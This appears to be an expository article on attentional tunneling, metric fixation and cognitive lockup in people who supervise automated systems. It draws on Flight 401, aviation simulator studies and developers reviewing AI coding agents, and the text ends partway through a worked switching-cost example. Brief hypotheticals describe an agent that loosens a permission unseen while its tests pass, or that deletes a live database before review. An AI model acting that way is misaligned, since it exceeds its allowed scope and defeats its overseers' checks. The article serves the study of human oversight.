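# Tunnel Vision and Metric Fixation in Human Supervision of Automated Agents

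## Supervising an automated agent: the basic ideas

Supervising an automated agent means directing and checking a system that carries out a task over many steps with little human input. The agent may be an aircraft autopilot, a controller in a chemical plant or an AI program that writes software. The supervisor is responsible for the agent's work and may watch it live, approve its steps or review its results. Skilled and busy supervisors sometimes lose sight of what the work is for. Some fixate on one part of the system and miss what happens elsewhere, which is tunnel vision in the everyday sense. Others judge the whole by one or a few convenient measures and neglect what those measures leave out, which is metric fixation. An air crash in 1972 shows that such lapses can happen in ordinary circumstances.

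### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

Late on December 29, 1972, a Lockheed L-1011 airliner was approaching Miami with 176 people aboard. The crew lowered the landing gear, but the green light that confirms the nose gear is locked did not come on. The captain raised and lowered the gear again, still got no light, and broke off the landing. *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the next eight minutes from the flight recorders.

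The aircraft climbed to 2,000 feet and headed out over the Everglades on a moonless night. The captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot. The first officer pulled out the light's lens assembly, and it jammed when he tried to put it back. The captain sent the second officer into a bay under the cockpit, where an optical sight gives a direct view of the nose gear. The second officer could see nothing in the dark, and an Eastern maintenance specialist riding in the cockpit went down to help. Meanwhile, the captain and first officer spent about two minutes discussing how the lens might have gone in wrong.

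The autopilot was on, but it had stopped holding altitude. A push of 15 or 20 pounds on the control wheel (the two autopilot computers had different thresholds) released the altitude-hold function and left the autopilot in a more basic mode, in which it kept the aircraft's attitude steady and responded to light pressure on the wheel. The engage lever did not move, and the only signs of the change were a light going out above the instrument panel and "ALT" vanishing from the pilots' displays. The NTSB thought it conceivable that the captain had leaned on the wheel while turning to speak to the second officer, because the data include a small downward jolt at that moment, 288 seconds before impact. The aircraft lost 100 feet, and the crew took 30 seconds to notice and correct it. Then, 160 seconds before impact, the engines began to lose power in steps. The investigators believed that one or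 both pilots had deliberately eased the throttles back to correct the speed, most probably using only the airspeed indicators. Because altitude hold was off, the aircraft began to descend.

When the aircraft was 250 feet too low, a half-second chime sounded. Nobody mentions it on the cockpit recording. According to *Lockheed Model L-1011*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, an amber light would normally have flashed as well, but Eastern had inhibited it below 2,500 feet. The altimeters and vertical speed indicators also showed the descent. About a minute after the chime, a controller in Miami saw a reading of 900 feet on the radar display. Brief false readings were common, and the controller, who had five other flights to handle, asked the crew only how things were coming along. They replied that they would like to turn back. About twenty seconds later, the first officer said,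 "We did something to the altitude." The aircraft hit the swamp seven seconds after that.

The crash killed 99 people, and two survivors died later of their injuries. The nose gear had been down and locked all along. Both bulbs in its indicator light had burned out, and the NTSB found no other malfunction in the aircraft before impact. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes, and it faulted the captain for not making sure that one pilot was watching the flight at all times.

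### What a supervisor does

Engineers call the crew's role that night supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes in systems that otherwise run automatically. They took the name from office managers, who give general directions, leave staff to turn them into detailed actions, and receive summaries in return. The supervisor of a machine similarly plans, instructs the computer, monitors its execution, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the experience. Parts of this cycle repeat at different speeds. While monitoring, the supervisor makes small adjustments at very short intervals. Interventions lead to new instructions at longer intervals, and lessons change the plan only after a long delay. Sheridan's short undated statement *Automation* lists diagnosis as a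 separate function between monitoring and intervening. The distinction fits Flight 401 well, because everyone in the cockpit was busy diagnosing, which left nobody monitoring.

The human supervisor remains responsible for the goals, in part because nobody can write all of them down. In 1984, Sheridan and Hennessy thought people were much better than computers at handling nonroutine situations in complex plants, partly because engineers could not quantify the criteria for good control. Computers have improved greatly since then, but it is still hard to state everything one wants, and some requirements remain unwritten and unmeasured. Anything a supervisor can read off a screen, such as a passing test or a satisfaction score, is at best a proxy measure, an observable quantity that stands for the goal. The supervisor also answers for the result. On Flight 401, the autopilot worked as its designers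 intended, and the finding of probable cause concerned the crew.

AI agents change where in the cycle the person works. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use AI coding agents on their own projects and asked them to draw how they supervised. The developers still planned and monitored, but their written plan now doubled as the agent's instructions, so the separate step of instructing the machine at the start mostly disappeared. The developers also had two stages that the older cycle does not list, waiting and reviewing finished work. While waiting, they left the agent running and did something else, such as planning another agent's task or watching YouTube. Review had been part of monitoring in the older cycle. Developers now read the changed code, ran tests and tried out the new feature, then sent corrections or made them by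 hand. In a sample of 30 online discussions among developers, Park and colleagues marked 366 passages about review and 73 about live monitoring, though what developers write about may not match how they spend their time.

Interviews gave similar results. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, 12 of them from one large company, and found that they rarely watched an agent while it worked. They set limits beforehand, drafted plans with the agent, and checked the output. These developers mostly delegated small tasks that finished quickly, so watching would have gained them little, but some people in the 2026 discussions reported leaving agents alone for days. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes this arrangement as control before and after the agent acts, with little during the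 action.

A supervisor can therefore review the agent's plan, its series of actions or its finished product, but none of these shows all of the work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a low-level command. Someone who reads only the finished code may never learn what else the agent did while writing it.

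### Situation awareness

To step in at the right moment, a supervisor has to know what is going on. Human-factors researchers call this situation awareness, and they usually follow the engineer Mica Endsley in dividing it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. Each level depends on the one before, though perceiving something does not guarantee understanding it.

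On Flight 401, different people failed at each of the lower two levels. The pilots did not perceive the descent. The Miami controller saw the reading of 900 feet but took it for a probable radar error, and so did not anticipate what would follow. Had the controller believed the reading, he would have realized that the aircraft had perhaps half a minute left, and would surely have asked the crew about their altitude.

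The idea also applies, more loosely, to finished work. A developer reviewing an agent's code has to see which files changed, understand what the changes do, and foresee how they will affect the rest of the program once people use it. Understanding the changes is harder when somebody else wrote the code. One developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues wanted to make a tiny change, something like a font size, but first spent quite a while working out the agent's code. Everything needed was on the screen, but the developer lacked the understanding that comes from having written the code.

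### Narrowed attention and narrowed criterion

A supervisor's attention has narrowed when they do not look at the evidence that matters, or do not switch to it in time. The pilots of Flight 401, for example, had working altimeters in front of them but did not check them in time. Researchers later named two forms of this narrowing. In attentional tunneling, people keep their attention on one source of information so long that they miss important events elsewhere. In cognitive lockup, people handle problems one after another, and so stay with the current one when another is more urgent.

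A different problem is a narrowed criterion, where the supervisor may look very carefully but judges the work by too few things. Several developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they treated passing tests as proof that an agent's code was correct, since test results are much quicker to read than code. But tests cover only the behavior that someone thought to test, so a developer can study every line of the results and still approve a silent defect, an error that the visible checks do not reveal. Other developers assumed that if the agent's plan was good, its code was too. A criterion can narrow through surrogation, in which people come to treat a proxy measure as the goal itself. Incentives can also narrow it, because a person whose bonus depends on a number has reason to watch that number whatever they think of it.

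The distinction matters mostly because the remedies differ. A louder chime, or the flashing light that Eastern had inhibited, might well have saved Flight 401. A stronger alert would not help the developer, who is already looking at the test results, which all pass. The developer needs a different test, or some reason to doubt that the tests are enough.

Real cases do mix narrowed attention with a narrowed criterion. Flight 401 is rightly remembered for narrowed attention. But if the NTSB was right about the throttles, someone on the flight also narrowed the criterion on a small scale, by making a deliberate correction and judging it by airspeed alone while the altitude fell.

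### Automation bias, complacency and vigilance decline

Older research on automation uses three terms for related failures, and any of them is easy to misuse as a label for everything that goes wrong between a person and a machine.

Automation bias means accepting an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues admitted that they had to trust the model whenever it used a software library they did not know. Tunnel vision can occur without such trust, as it did when the crew of Flight 401 spent their last minutes on an indicator because they doubted it.

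Complacency means checking a system less than the situation warrants because it has worked well so far, like a pilot who stops glancing at the altimeter in cruise because the autopilot has held altitude on every previous flight. Complacency can narrow attention, and it may have done so here. The NTSB heard testimony that pilots depended on their autopilots more than the designers had anticipated, but in its probable cause it mentioned only preoccupation with the landing gear. Investigators cannot tell from the recordings how much complacency and preoccupation each contributed, because a pilot who trusts the autopilot too much and a pilot too absorbed to think about it would both say nothing about it.

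Vigilance decline is the drop in detection during a long, uneventful watch, as when a radar operator catches faint echoes early in a shift and misses similar ones later. Time and monotony are enough to cause it, even without misplaced trust or a competing task. It is a poor explanation for Flight 401, where the autopilot had been on for about six busy minutes since the aborted landing.

### When narrowing becomes a failure

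Sheridan and Hennessy state that a supervisor cannot be aware of all events in a complex system at once, and their ideal system would supply only the information that a decision requires. Supervisors therefore have to leave some things out, and they need skill to choose which things and for how long.

Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, calculated how long a supervisor should wait between looks at a process to get the greatest benefit, assuming that the supervisor resets the controls after each look using the best information available. The method, Bayesian preposterior analysis, estimates in advance how much an observation would improve the next decision on average. Right after a look, another look would usually improve it very little. As the last reading goes stale, the expected gain grows until it outweighs the loss from turning away from other work. A supervisor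 who follows the best schedule therefore spends much of the time not looking at the process.

A missed event is therefore weak evidence of complacency, since even the best schedule of looking will sometimes miss something. Calling a supervisor complacent requires a standard for how much they should have looked. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* computes one for people who fly a simulator while automation handles one of their tasks. In that model, the best pattern of looking is the same however reliable the automation is. In data from earlier experiments, people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable had the worse pattern by the model's standard.

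Criteria require similar judgment, with less mathematics to guide it. Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the developers' shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than anyone can read. That seems right, but a necessary shortcut can still be unsafe, and they leave open which ones are worth keeping. One of their interviewees gave a condition for a safe shortcut, saying that nobody would need to look at the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the product's designers wanted. The reasoning is sound, but that guarantee is very hard to give. A developer in the study by Park and colleagues described the same difficulty with plans, which cannot hold all of one's intent. The agent fills the gaps by guessing, and people discover the guesses only at review.

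Narrowing becomes a failure when the part left out could defeat the overall goal and nothing will bring it back to the supervisor's attention in time to act. Regular checks, a colleague assigned only to watch that part, or an alarm that people notice would be enough. By this standard, two people on Flight 401 could reasonably work on a light bulb. The failure began when the captain assigned tasks without telling anyone to monitor the altitude, well before the chime sounded. Similarly, a developer can watch videos while an agent edits a separate copy of the code, provided that a proper review follows. If the agent can delete the company's live database in the meantime, the review will come too late.

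## Where supervisors look and what they miss

Sheridan worked out how often a supervisor should look at a process. It takes experiments to learn where supervisors actually look and what they miss while looking there. Most of the evidence comes from aviation, because researchers can track a pilot's eyes in a simulator while staging hazards such as a truck crossing the runway.

The psychologist Christopher Wickens gave attentional tunneling its working definition, which Begault, Christopher and colleagues (2016) quote in *A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling*. A person tunnels by staying with one source of information, one theory of what is wrong or one goal "for a duration that is longer than optimal". The optimal duration depends on how much the person can expect to lose by ignoring everything else. *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (Wickens, 2005) names four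 conditions that produce tunneling: head-up displays, compelling 3D displays, fault-finding and complacency about automation.

Staring at one thing for a long time is therefore not tunneling in itself. A pilot in thick cloud, for example, should look at little besides the flight instruments. The definition also covers attention to a goal. The crew of Flight 401 tunneled as much on getting the lens back in as on the light itself.

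This definition is hard to apply to a single case because somebody has to work out what the optimum was. Experimenters mostly compare groups instead. They show the same unexpected event to pilots with different displays and count how many in each group miss it. If one display raises the number of misses and nothing else differs, its users were giving it too much attention, at least with respect to that event.

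### What draws the eye

Wickens and several collaborators built a model of where people look, called SEEV after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. As Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, describe it, the model treats a scene as a set of areas, such as an altimeter, a map display or the view through the windshield. It then scores how strongly each area attracts the eye:

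attraction = salience − effort + expectancy + value

The modeler can give each term a different weight.

Salience is how much an area stands out, which depends largely on its contrast with the background. Effort is the work of moving attention to the area, and it grows with the distance between displays. Expectancy is the chance of seeing something new, which the model estimates from how often the area changes. In rough air, for instance, an artificial horizon changes far more often than a fuel gauge.

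Value is the priority of a task multiplied by the relevance of the area to that task. In *Display Compellingness*, a review for the FAA, Wickens and Yeh (2018) use a flying example to show why the model multiplies the two. Keeping the aircraft level is a pilot's most important task, and in clear weather the real horizon and the artificial one are equally relevant to it. In cloud the pilot cannot see the real horizon, so the view outside has no value for that task, however high the task's priority.

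A computer program moves a simulated eye from area to area according to these scores. Wickens and colleagues report that SEEV predicted more than 90% of the variance in how pilots divided their looking time in three studies of light-aircraft flying, and 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator.

Expectancy and value are good reasons to look somewhere, but salience and effort often are not. *Executive Control*, a textbook chapter by Wickens and McCarley, calls salience and effort nuisance properties. An ideal supervisor would use only expectancy and value to decide where to look, but the model includes salience and effort because they also affect where real people look.

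But even expectancy can mislead. An altimeter hardly changes while the autopilot holds altitude, so a pilot who relies on expectancy will look at it less, right up to the moment the autopilot disengages.

The same four terms would also apply to a supervisor viewing an AI agent's work on a screen, though these researchers did not try this. Suppose the agent has passed its tests but has also loosened a permission in a configuration file. The green test summary stands out, sits at the top of the page and changes with every run. The permission is a line of pale text three clicks away, in a file that rarely changes. It may matter more than anything on the page, but of the four terms, only value would draw the supervisor's attention to it.

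### From glances to a miss rate

SEEV predicts where people look but not whether they will notice something. An extension called N-SEEV, where the N stands for noticing, adds an event, which is a change in one of the areas while the simulated eye scans them. The event has its own salience, expectancy and value. A flashing red warning, for example, is salient and important but perhaps unexpected, whereas an aircraft straying onto the runway may be important but neither salient nor expected.

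How soon the eye reaches the event depends partly on where the eye was when the event began, so Wickens and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times for each condition to get a spread of noticing times. They assumed two fixations (pauses of the eye) per second and counted an event as a miss if the eye did not land on it within 7.5 seconds. The predicted miss rate is the share of runs that ended in a miss.

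A simplified calculation illustrates how strongly the chance of missing an area depends on its share of a pilot's fixations. At two fixations a second, a pilot makes 15 in 7.5 seconds. If each fixation independently has a 5% chance of landing on a certain panel, the chance that none of the 15 does is 0.95^15, or about 46%. If the panel gets 10% of fixations, the chance is 0.90^15, or about 21%. Reducing it to 5% would take about 18% of all fixations, a share that a pilot can give to at most five areas. In the real model, fixations are not independent, because the next one depends on the effort of getting there from the current one. A salient event can also attract the eye.

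The time limit matters just as much. On Flight 401, the altimeters showed the descent for roughly two minutes, which is enough time for about 240 fixations. If a pilot had directed even 2% of those fixations at the altimeter, the chance of never looking at it would have been under 1%. Bad luck in an ordinary scan is a poor explanation for the crash. Either the pilots had practically stopped scanning their altimeters, or they looked and didn't notice what the altimeters showed.

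Wickens and colleagues got the two fixations per second and the 7.5-second limit by fitting the model to an earlier experiment, in which people tried to notice changes in a simulation of the small labels that show pilots the autopilot's mode. With those settings, the model's predictions correlated with the results at better than .95. The team had adjusted the model to match these results, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, and they needed other data to test the model.

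### What pilots missed in simulators

For the test, Wickens and colleagues searched the aviation literature for realistic simulator studies in which the pilot faced an unexpected event, such as another aircraft or a radio tower in the flight path, or a warning light coming on. They found 34 studies and could classify 25 of them by the phase of flight, the location of the event, how surprising it was, and whether the pilot had either of two advanced displays. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009), a companion paper, counts 26 papers with usable miss rates and adds results on some other cockpit technology.

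The researchers added up raw counts instead of averaging percentages, so that larger studies would count for more. Hooey and colleagues illustrate this with one study in which pilots missed 1 event out of 5 and another in which they missed 30 out of 50. Adding the counts gives 31 missed out of 55, or 56%, while averaging the two rates gives 40%.

Pilots missed 32% of the events overall. All of the events were clearly visible, and Hooey and colleagues say pilots could certainly have detected them if they had expected them and directed their attention to the right place.

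Pilots missed 50% of events outside the window when the event was the first unexpected one they had met in the experiment, and 23% when it was a later one. They missed 41% of events inside the cockpit in both cases. Hooey and colleagues suggest that pilots bring expectations from real flying, where trouble on the instrument panel is much more common than an obstacle outside. Even the first cockpit event may therefore not have been a complete surprise.

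The two advanced displays were the highway in the sky and the head-up display. A highway-in-the-sky display draws the planned route in perspective, as a path or tunnel through the air that the pilot steers along. In these studies it was always on the instrument panel, below the windshield. A head-up display puts flight information on a transparent surface in the pilot's forward view. The table shows the share of events that pilots missed with and without each display.

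| Display | Events | Missed with display | Missed without display |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Highway in the sky | First surprise, outside | 55% | 33% |
| Highway in the sky | All outside events | 45% | 22% |
| Head-up display | All events | 39% | 31% |
| Head-up display | Outside events | 36% | 27% |
| Head-up display | Cockpit events (difference not significant) | 46% | 51% |
| Head-up display | First surprise (difference not significant) | 37% | 48% |
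| Head-up display | Later events | 40% | 28% |

The results for the highway in the sky are clear, but those for head-up displays are harder to interpret. Pilots with a head-up display seem to have handled the first surprise better than pilots without one. But several of the studies without a head-up display gave pilots a highway in the sky, which would have raised the number of misses in that group.

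Hooey and colleagues also looked at four studies in which air traffic control gave pilots a faulty instruction. These are about as close as the simulator studies come to a supervisor reading an agent's output. Pilots missed 69% of the errors when the instruction came only as text on a screen, and 38% when they heard it as well. They did worst with instructions that were possible to follow but inappropriate, such as a clearance to turn onto an occupied taxiway, missing 85% of these when they came only as text. Adding a picture of the route made almost no difference overall, though it may have helped a little with the inappropriate instructions.

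Wickens and colleagues then ran N-SEEV on six conditions from the pooled data, in three pairs: outside versus cockpit events, first versus later surprises, and highway versus no highway. Predicted and observed miss rates correlated at r = .73. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the observed rate, and four were within 7.

That is a respectable result across such different studies, but it rests on only six points. A correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance about one time in ten. The test was also not fully independent of the model. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that their only firm basis for the 7.5-second limit was that it fitted best, and that it also gave the best correlation with the pooled data. They also chose the six conditions after seeing the results, because those comparisons had plenty of data and large effects.

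The pooled studies differed in many ways besides the ones the researchers sorted them by, so some comparisons, including the head-up one, mix two effects. The researchers also used a lenient threshold for significance, accepting a 10% chance of a false positive instead of the usual 5%. This matters little for the highway, whose effect would have passed a 1% threshold. In many of the studies, pilots flew alone, and a second pilot would presumably catch more.

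*Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), a conference version of the same work, gives some different figures, which is a further reason not to rely on exact numbers. It reports that pilots without the highway missed 26% of surprising outside events, while the journal article reports 33%. It also reports that pilots missed more events outside than inside, 55% against 19%, while the journal article reports the opposite. That pair of figures may just be a slip, because the conference paper's own summary describes an advantage for the forward view. Both versions report that pilots with the highway missed 55% of the surprising outside events.

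Wickens and colleagues then applied the model to planned cockpit procedures. In one, pilots would keep their own distance from other traffic by watching a special display. The model predicted that a pilot working alone would miss 52% of surprising outside events while doing this, and 83% if an engine failed at the same time. These figures are only model predictions, but they raise a worry about any plan to make a system safer by giving its supervisor one more thing to watch.

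### Why a better display can hide more

Wickens and Yeh call a display compelling if it attracts attention at the expense of other displays and tasks. They cite seven experiments, compiled by Wickens and Alexander in 2009, that tested a "highway in the sky" display on a 3D picture of the terrain. Pilots generally followed their route more accurately with this display than with conventional instruments, but they missed 52% of unexpected hazards with it, compared with 28% with conventional instruments. A typical hazard was a blimp or an unmanned aircraft visible through the window but not shown on any cockpit navigation display. Wickens and Hooey probably pooled some of the same experiments, so the two results should not count as separate confirmations.

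The same glances can produce both effects. Without the highway, a pilot has to piece together altitude, heading and position from separate instruments. The highway combines them in one picture that responds to every movement of the controls. In SEEV's terms, this gives the central display more value and more expectancy. Wickens and colleagues set both at the maximum of 1.0 with the highway, and at 0.3 and 0.4 without it. Each extra look at the display makes the steering a little more precise, but some of these looks replace looks out of the window. In the simplified calculation above, halving an area's share of looks from 10% to 5% more than doubled the chance of missing an event there.

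The pilot sees at once that the highway display improves steering, but can't see its drawback until a blimp appears. An evaluator who measured only how well pilots kept to the route would also miss the drawback, and would call the display a clear success.

Iani and Wickens (2007), in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, point out that the word "compelling" risks being circular, because people may call a display compelling simply because its users are hard to interrupt. In their experiment, forty pilots flew simulated approaches, half with a tunnel display and half with written heading and altitude commands. On the last approach, a storm on the map changed direction shortly before the pilots had to choose between two routes. The tunnel pilots strayed an average of 14.8 meters from their path, against 202.6 meters for the others. Contrary to the expected pattern, 60% of the tunnel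 pilots also noticed the storm's change of direction, compared with 20% of the others.

The experimenters tested few pilots and asked them only afterward what they had noticed. Still, the result makes sense if noticing an event depends on where it happens and how much attention the pilot has left. The storm map was in a corner of the same screen as the tunnel, so the pilots did not have to look far. Flying through the tunnel was probably also easier than working from written commands. Iani and Wickens accept that such a display may still keep pilots from noticing very unusual events, but their experiment rules out the idea that a vivid display always makes people worse at noticing everything else.

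*A Comparison of Compellingness Versus Difficulty in Attentional Tunneling Effects* (2025), a dissertation, supports the point about spare attention. People worked on several computer tasks at once, and the experimenter made one task either compelling or plain, and either easy or hard. Difficulty affected tunneling more than compellingness did. People did worst on the competing task, and in responding to a rare event at the end, when the task was both compelling and hard. A display that makes the main job easier may therefore free some of the attention it takes up.

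Displays that point to a target can also discourage people from checking it. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) had 56 people search a room containing 48 objects for a target. Some had help from an augmented-reality headset, which showed an arrow to the target, a small map with the target marked, or a picture of it. For one group, the cue was wrong on 17% of trials. The arrow and the map, which gave the target's location, helped more than the picture. But the most effective cue was also the one people were most likely to follow blindly when it was wrong. Warden and colleagues also describe earlier research in which headset cues produced automation bias about the objects they pointed to, and tunneling that made people worse at detecting other, high-priority threats that the headset had not marked.

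Head-up displays need a somewhat different explanation, since the pilot is already looking toward the windshield. Wickens and Yeh report the usual one, which is that people select what to attend to partly by depth. A pilot concentrating on nearby symbols filters out the distant scene behind them, even though both are in view. An earlier meta-analysis of 22 studies found that head-up displays were better overall than the same information shown lower down, and reliably worse only for unexpected events during landing. Wickens and Yeh conclude that the advantages far outweigh the disadvantages, which shrink when the symbols move in step with the outside objects they represent.

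### Looking without seeing

Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. In the best-known demonstration, people counting basketball passes fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game.

*Predicting Inattentional Blindness with Pupillary Response in a Simulated Flight Task* (Kennedy, 2021) cites several studies in which people who missed an object had looked at it for about as long as people who noticed it. This is a problem for the N-SEEV model, which treats an event as noticed once the eye lands on it in time. A model based only on fixations will tend to predict too few misses, unless something else in it compensates.

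Experts also miss things they aren't looking for. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013), 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The last case included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not see it, and eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it.

Radiologists can also miss unexpected abnormalities that, unlike the gorilla, are medically important. In *The Invisible Breast Cancer* (Williams et al., 2021), about two thirds of 50 radiologists missed a large breast mass on a scan while searching for lung nodules. In another group, told to look for a wider range of abnormalities, almost nobody missed it. The radiologists in both groups knew what a breast mass looks like, so the difference most likely came from their instructions. A developer who reviews an agent's code only to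 see whether it fixes a certain bug is in much the same position as the first group.

In *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*, Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues (2017) had 60 people who were not pilots fly a simplified landing in a simulator. Automation did all of the flying for one group and controlled only the speed for another, while the rest had no automation. The researchers told the people with automation to monitor it and report any deviations, but there were none. About ten seconds before touchdown, a truck drove onto the runway.

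Seventy percent of the participants failed to report the truck. The rate was 85% with full automation, 75% with none and 50% with partial automation. So participants with full automation, who had the least to do, were at least as likely to miss the truck as those flying by hand. Afterward, everyone was asked whether they had seen anything on or above the runway, among other questions, which gave them a fairly obvious hint. When they flew the landing again, half missed a small plane that crossed in front of them. The miss rate fell to 45% with full automation and 35% with partial automation, but only to 70% among those flying by hand.

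Kennedy and colleagues think the full-automation group had attention to spare and began to use it, and that group did rate the second landing as more demanding than the first. The people flying by hand had much less attention to spare, so the hint helped them little. With about 20 people per group and no trained pilots, the exact rates mean little for airlines, but the pattern suggests that a reminder to look around helps underoccupied supervisors more than busy ones.

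In data from the same experiment, Kennedy found that people with wider pupils were more likely to see the truck. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, and they were wider in people who rated the task as more demanding. Pupil size might therefore help to show when a supervisor is looking at the scene without paying attention to it, which gaze records alone cannot show.

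## Why supervisors stay with one problem while another grows

Supervisors in cognitive lockup deal with problems strictly in turn. They may notice a more urgent problem but leave it until they have finished the current one.

*Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup in airline pilots* (Singh, 2025) describes a case from HUMAN, a European research project that used a computer model of a pilot. The simulated pilot is cruising and watching a thunderstorm near the destination to judge whether to divert when an engine fails. The pilot recognizes the failure but keeps watching the storm, and turns to the engine only some time later. A pilot with attentional tunneling would not have noticed the failure. A louder alarm might help that pilot, but the simulated pilot would get no new information from it, having already recognized the failure.

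Many papers use Flight 401 as the standard example of cognitive lockup. Singh's review suggests that distraction and a failure to detect the problem describe it better. That seems right, because the pilots did not know they were descending until the last few seconds and so were not putting off a problem they knew about.

### Faults in plants and ships

Moray and Rotenberg defined cognitive lockup in 1989, in a study of people supervising a simulated thermal-hydraulic plant with four subsystems. Mioch, Looije and Neerincx summarize the experiment in *Developing a Model of Cognitive Lockup for User Interface Engineering*. In one scenario a single fault occurred, and in another a second fault appeared in a different subsystem before anyone could have dealt with the first. People turned to the second fault much later than to the first, and Moray and Rotenberg attributed the delay to limits on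 how much information a person can process.

A delay like that does not prove that people made a mistake. Anyone who can repair only one fault at a time will get to the second one later, and if the two are equally serious, finishing the first may be right. An experiment can demonstrate an error only if the second problem is clearly more urgent, or if people could easily stop it from growing while they finish the first.

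In *The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making*, Kerstholt, Passenier and colleagues (1996) had participants supervise four independent subsystems of a ship. When a subsystem drifted out of range, participants had to request more information and diagnose the cause before they could correct the fault. If another fault appeared meanwhile, they could stabilize it to gain time for the diagnosis, but most didn't. They tended to carry on with the fault they were already diagnosing, and neglected to monitor the rest of the ship while they did so. Participants differed a great deal in strategy and reasoning ability, so this tendency does not describe everyone.

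False alarms make the problem worse. In *Fault management in supervisory control* (Kerstholt and Passenier, 2000), 39 students from maritime courses diagnosed real and false disturbances on a simulated ship. The false alarms changed how often the students checked each subsystem and made them slower to solve problems. The students again tended to take disturbances one at a time, and the researchers gave this as one reason they coped badly when faults spread. When someone works this way, every real fault has to wait while they investigate a false alarm.

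*Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures* (Jipp, 2016) provides better support for the limited-capacity explanation. Eighty-five people monitored automated aircraft functions, and in some runs one failure followed another. The autopilot failed first and then an engine, according to *Personnel selection, training could mitigate effects of cognitive lock-up in automation operators* (2016), a press summary of the study. People reacted more slowly to the later failure. Those who did better on standard tests of working memory and sustained attention had a small advantage on the first failure and a larger one on the second. We would expect this if the first failure had used up capacity that people needed for the second, but the same abilities might also help a person decide which failure matters more.

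### Fires on a ship

Meij (2004) tried to separate the possible causes in *Sticking to plans*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam. Participants fought simulated fires on a ship. They clicked on a fire when they saw it, then worked out how urgent it was and how to put it out. Sometimes a second fire broke out while the first was burning. The clicks let Meij tell fires that participants had missed from fires they had left waiting. According to Mioch and colleagues, participants detected the second fire but did not deal with it until the first was out.

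Meij also made the task more complex, either by making the diagnosis harder or by starting the second fire in the middle of it. Neither change affected the amount of lockup. This is some evidence against the idea that people stay with one problem because they lack the capacity to switch, since a harder diagnosis should leave them with less spare capacity.

Mioch and colleagues report that the amount people had already invested in the first fire and the time it would take to finish did make lockup more likely. Schreuder and Mioch (2011), in *The effect of time pressure and task completion*, give a more detailed account that does not fit easily with this. They report that people who had invested a lot stayed with the first fire if they had nearly put it out, but tended to abandon it if much work remained. Lockup also became less common, though it did not disappear, when the benefits of switching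 obviously outweighed the drawbacks. Meij concluded that people's decisions were biased, because switching had to have disproportionately few drawbacks before they would do it.

Schreuder and Mioch then ran their own version of the experiment with 46 people. To put out a normal fire, participants first had to ask several questions about it, each of which froze the controls for four seconds. In the test scenarios, an urgent fire broke out after they had asked either one or three questions. Participants gained three points for saving the ship from an urgent fire and lost three if it burned down. For a normal fire, they gained or lost one point. The highest scorer won 20 euros. Participants did not know that the researchers had set the timing so that anyone who finished the normal fire first would lose the urgent one.

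People finished the normal fire first in 11% of scenarios when the urgent fire broke out early, but in 43% when they were one question from the end. They also took longer to switch when they were near the end, averaging 5.9 seconds compared with 4.1. Lockup fell from 34% to 21% overall when they met the same scenarios again, but being close to the end still made a difference.

Some of this may have been sensible. With one question left, finishing would delay the urgent fire by only a few seconds, and people could not see how long the urgent fire would take to burn down. The points also gave people a reason to gamble when the normal fire's deadline was close. Switching then meant saving the urgent fire and losing the normal one, for a total of two points. Finishing first would bring four points if both fires could be saved and minus two if the urgent one burned down, so it was the better bet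 for anyone who thought the chance of saving both was above two in three.

That excuse did not apply when the normal fire's deadline was far off. Participants could see from a timer that they had plenty of time to put out the urgent fire, come back and collect all four points. Finishing the normal fire first gained them nothing and risked losing the urgent one. Yet Schreuder and Mioch found no significant difference between the two situations. This is the experiment's best evidence that people were drawn to finishing for its own sake.

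### A model of the cost of switching

The absence of any effect of time pressure was a problem for a model that Mioch had already helped to build. The model, which Mioch and colleagues designed to predict pilots' errors, keeps a list of active goals and gives each a priority. An expert sets the initial priority, which then rises for as long as the goal waits. The simulated pilot leaves the current task only under this condition:

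new task's priority > current task's priority + switching cost

The switching cost depends on how hurried the pilot is and how much else there is to do:

switching cost = base cost × (time pressure + number of active goals)

Time pressure is the time the current task requires divided by the time available for it. A 25-second task with 100 seconds available has a time pressure of 0.25. The model treats any value below 0.75 as zero, in line with earlier research in which people became overloaded once their tasks took up 70–80% of the available time.

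Suppose an operator is resetting a pump, a task with a priority of 40, when a boiler begins to overheat. The boiler has a priority of 65, and these are the only two active goals. The base cost is 10, and the reset takes 45 seconds.

| | Low time pressure | High time pressure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time available for the reset | 180 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Time pressure | 0.25 (counts as 0) | 0.9 |
| Switching cost | 10 × (0 + 2) = 20 | 10 × (0.9 + 2) = 29 |
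| Priority the boiler must exceed | 60 | 69 |
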